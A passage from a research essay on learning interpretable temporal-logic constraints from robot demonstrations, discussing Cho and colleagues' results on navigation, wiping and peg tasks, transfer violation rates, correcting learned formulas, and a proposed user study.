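| Navigation 2 | visit red, then green, then blue | thresholds differ by 0.001, and the logic has another form | 18.5% |
| Wiping | press firmly between two points and avoid contact elsewhere | force limits of 1.661 and 0.062 instead of 1.6 and 0.05 | 0% |
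| Peg | tilt the peg past 34.88° while keeping contact | 34.68°, with an added upper limit of 39.44° | 11.2% |

The second navigation rule tells the agent where to go, even though its cost, like that of a prohibition, is never negative and is zero on the expert's behaviour. This is possible because a constraint on whole trajectories can forbid every trajectory that leaves something out, which amounts to an instruction to include it. A learned rule therefore may not read like a list of things to avoid, even when constraints can only forbid.

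The learned version of this rule is also hard to read. In words, it is "(eventually blue, until green), until red", which lists the colours in the reverse of the order in which the agent must visit them. The rule usually enforces the right order, but if the agent starts at red, the outer "until" is satisfied at once and the agent never has to visit green or blue.

Cho and colleagues do not say what caused the 18.5% of violations. Starting positions at red are probably too rare to explain them all. The small errors in the thresholds are also an unlikely cause, because dividing the published average depth of violation by the violation rate gives about 0.19 per violating trajectory, far more than 0.001. The formula probably permits other wrong routes, and a reader can look for them much more easily in the formula than in the weights of a network.

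A readable rule does not guarantee that the learner will follow it. When Cho and colleagues trained new policies for the peg task in unfamiliar environments, 63.3% of trajectories broke the true rule, compared with 11.2% in the test of the example formula. They attribute the high rate partly to the Lagrange multiplier, which lets the learner trade violations for reward. They also note that a single bad time step makes a trajectory count as a violation, and that most violations were slight.

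The other methods did worse at transfer, with violation rates above 85.9% in every case except a hierarchical version of AIRL on the wiping task, where it often got stuck at the start. The constraint-learning baselines included the methods of Anwar and colleagues and Kim and colleagues, which assign a cost to each state-action pair and cannot represent "until". The comparison shows the value of being able to express the right kind of rule, but it does not measure how easily people understand the result. All the methods received features chosen for relevance to the true constraints, such as the distance from the peg to the hole, so some of the readability again came from the designer.

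### Correcting what has been learned

A written rule should also be easier to correct. The learned peg rule includes an upper limit of 39.44° that the true rule does not have, and an engineer who noticed this could delete that part of the formula. The engineer could also change a threshold without affecting anything else. Changing one prohibition in a neural network usually requires more training, which may change its output for other states.

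Cho and colleagues print the learned and true formulas side by side, but they do not test whether users can find or repair the errors. Gaurav and colleagues judge their highway maps by whether the rules make sense for driving, without asking drivers or engineers to use the maps. These examples show that specialists can learn something from the output, but neither is direct evidence that people understand constraints better than rewards.

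To test this fairly, researchers could train two versions of a network on the same demonstrations, with the same inputs, nominal reward and type of display. The learned term could only penalise in one version, but could also reward in the other. Participants would predict which of two routes the learner takes, look for a deliberately added error and try to correct it. The researchers would then train new learners on the corrected versions and count the violations. If shaping is the main obstacle to reading signed terms, the penalty-only version should help most when participants judge single entries, and much less when the display already shows the total for each route.
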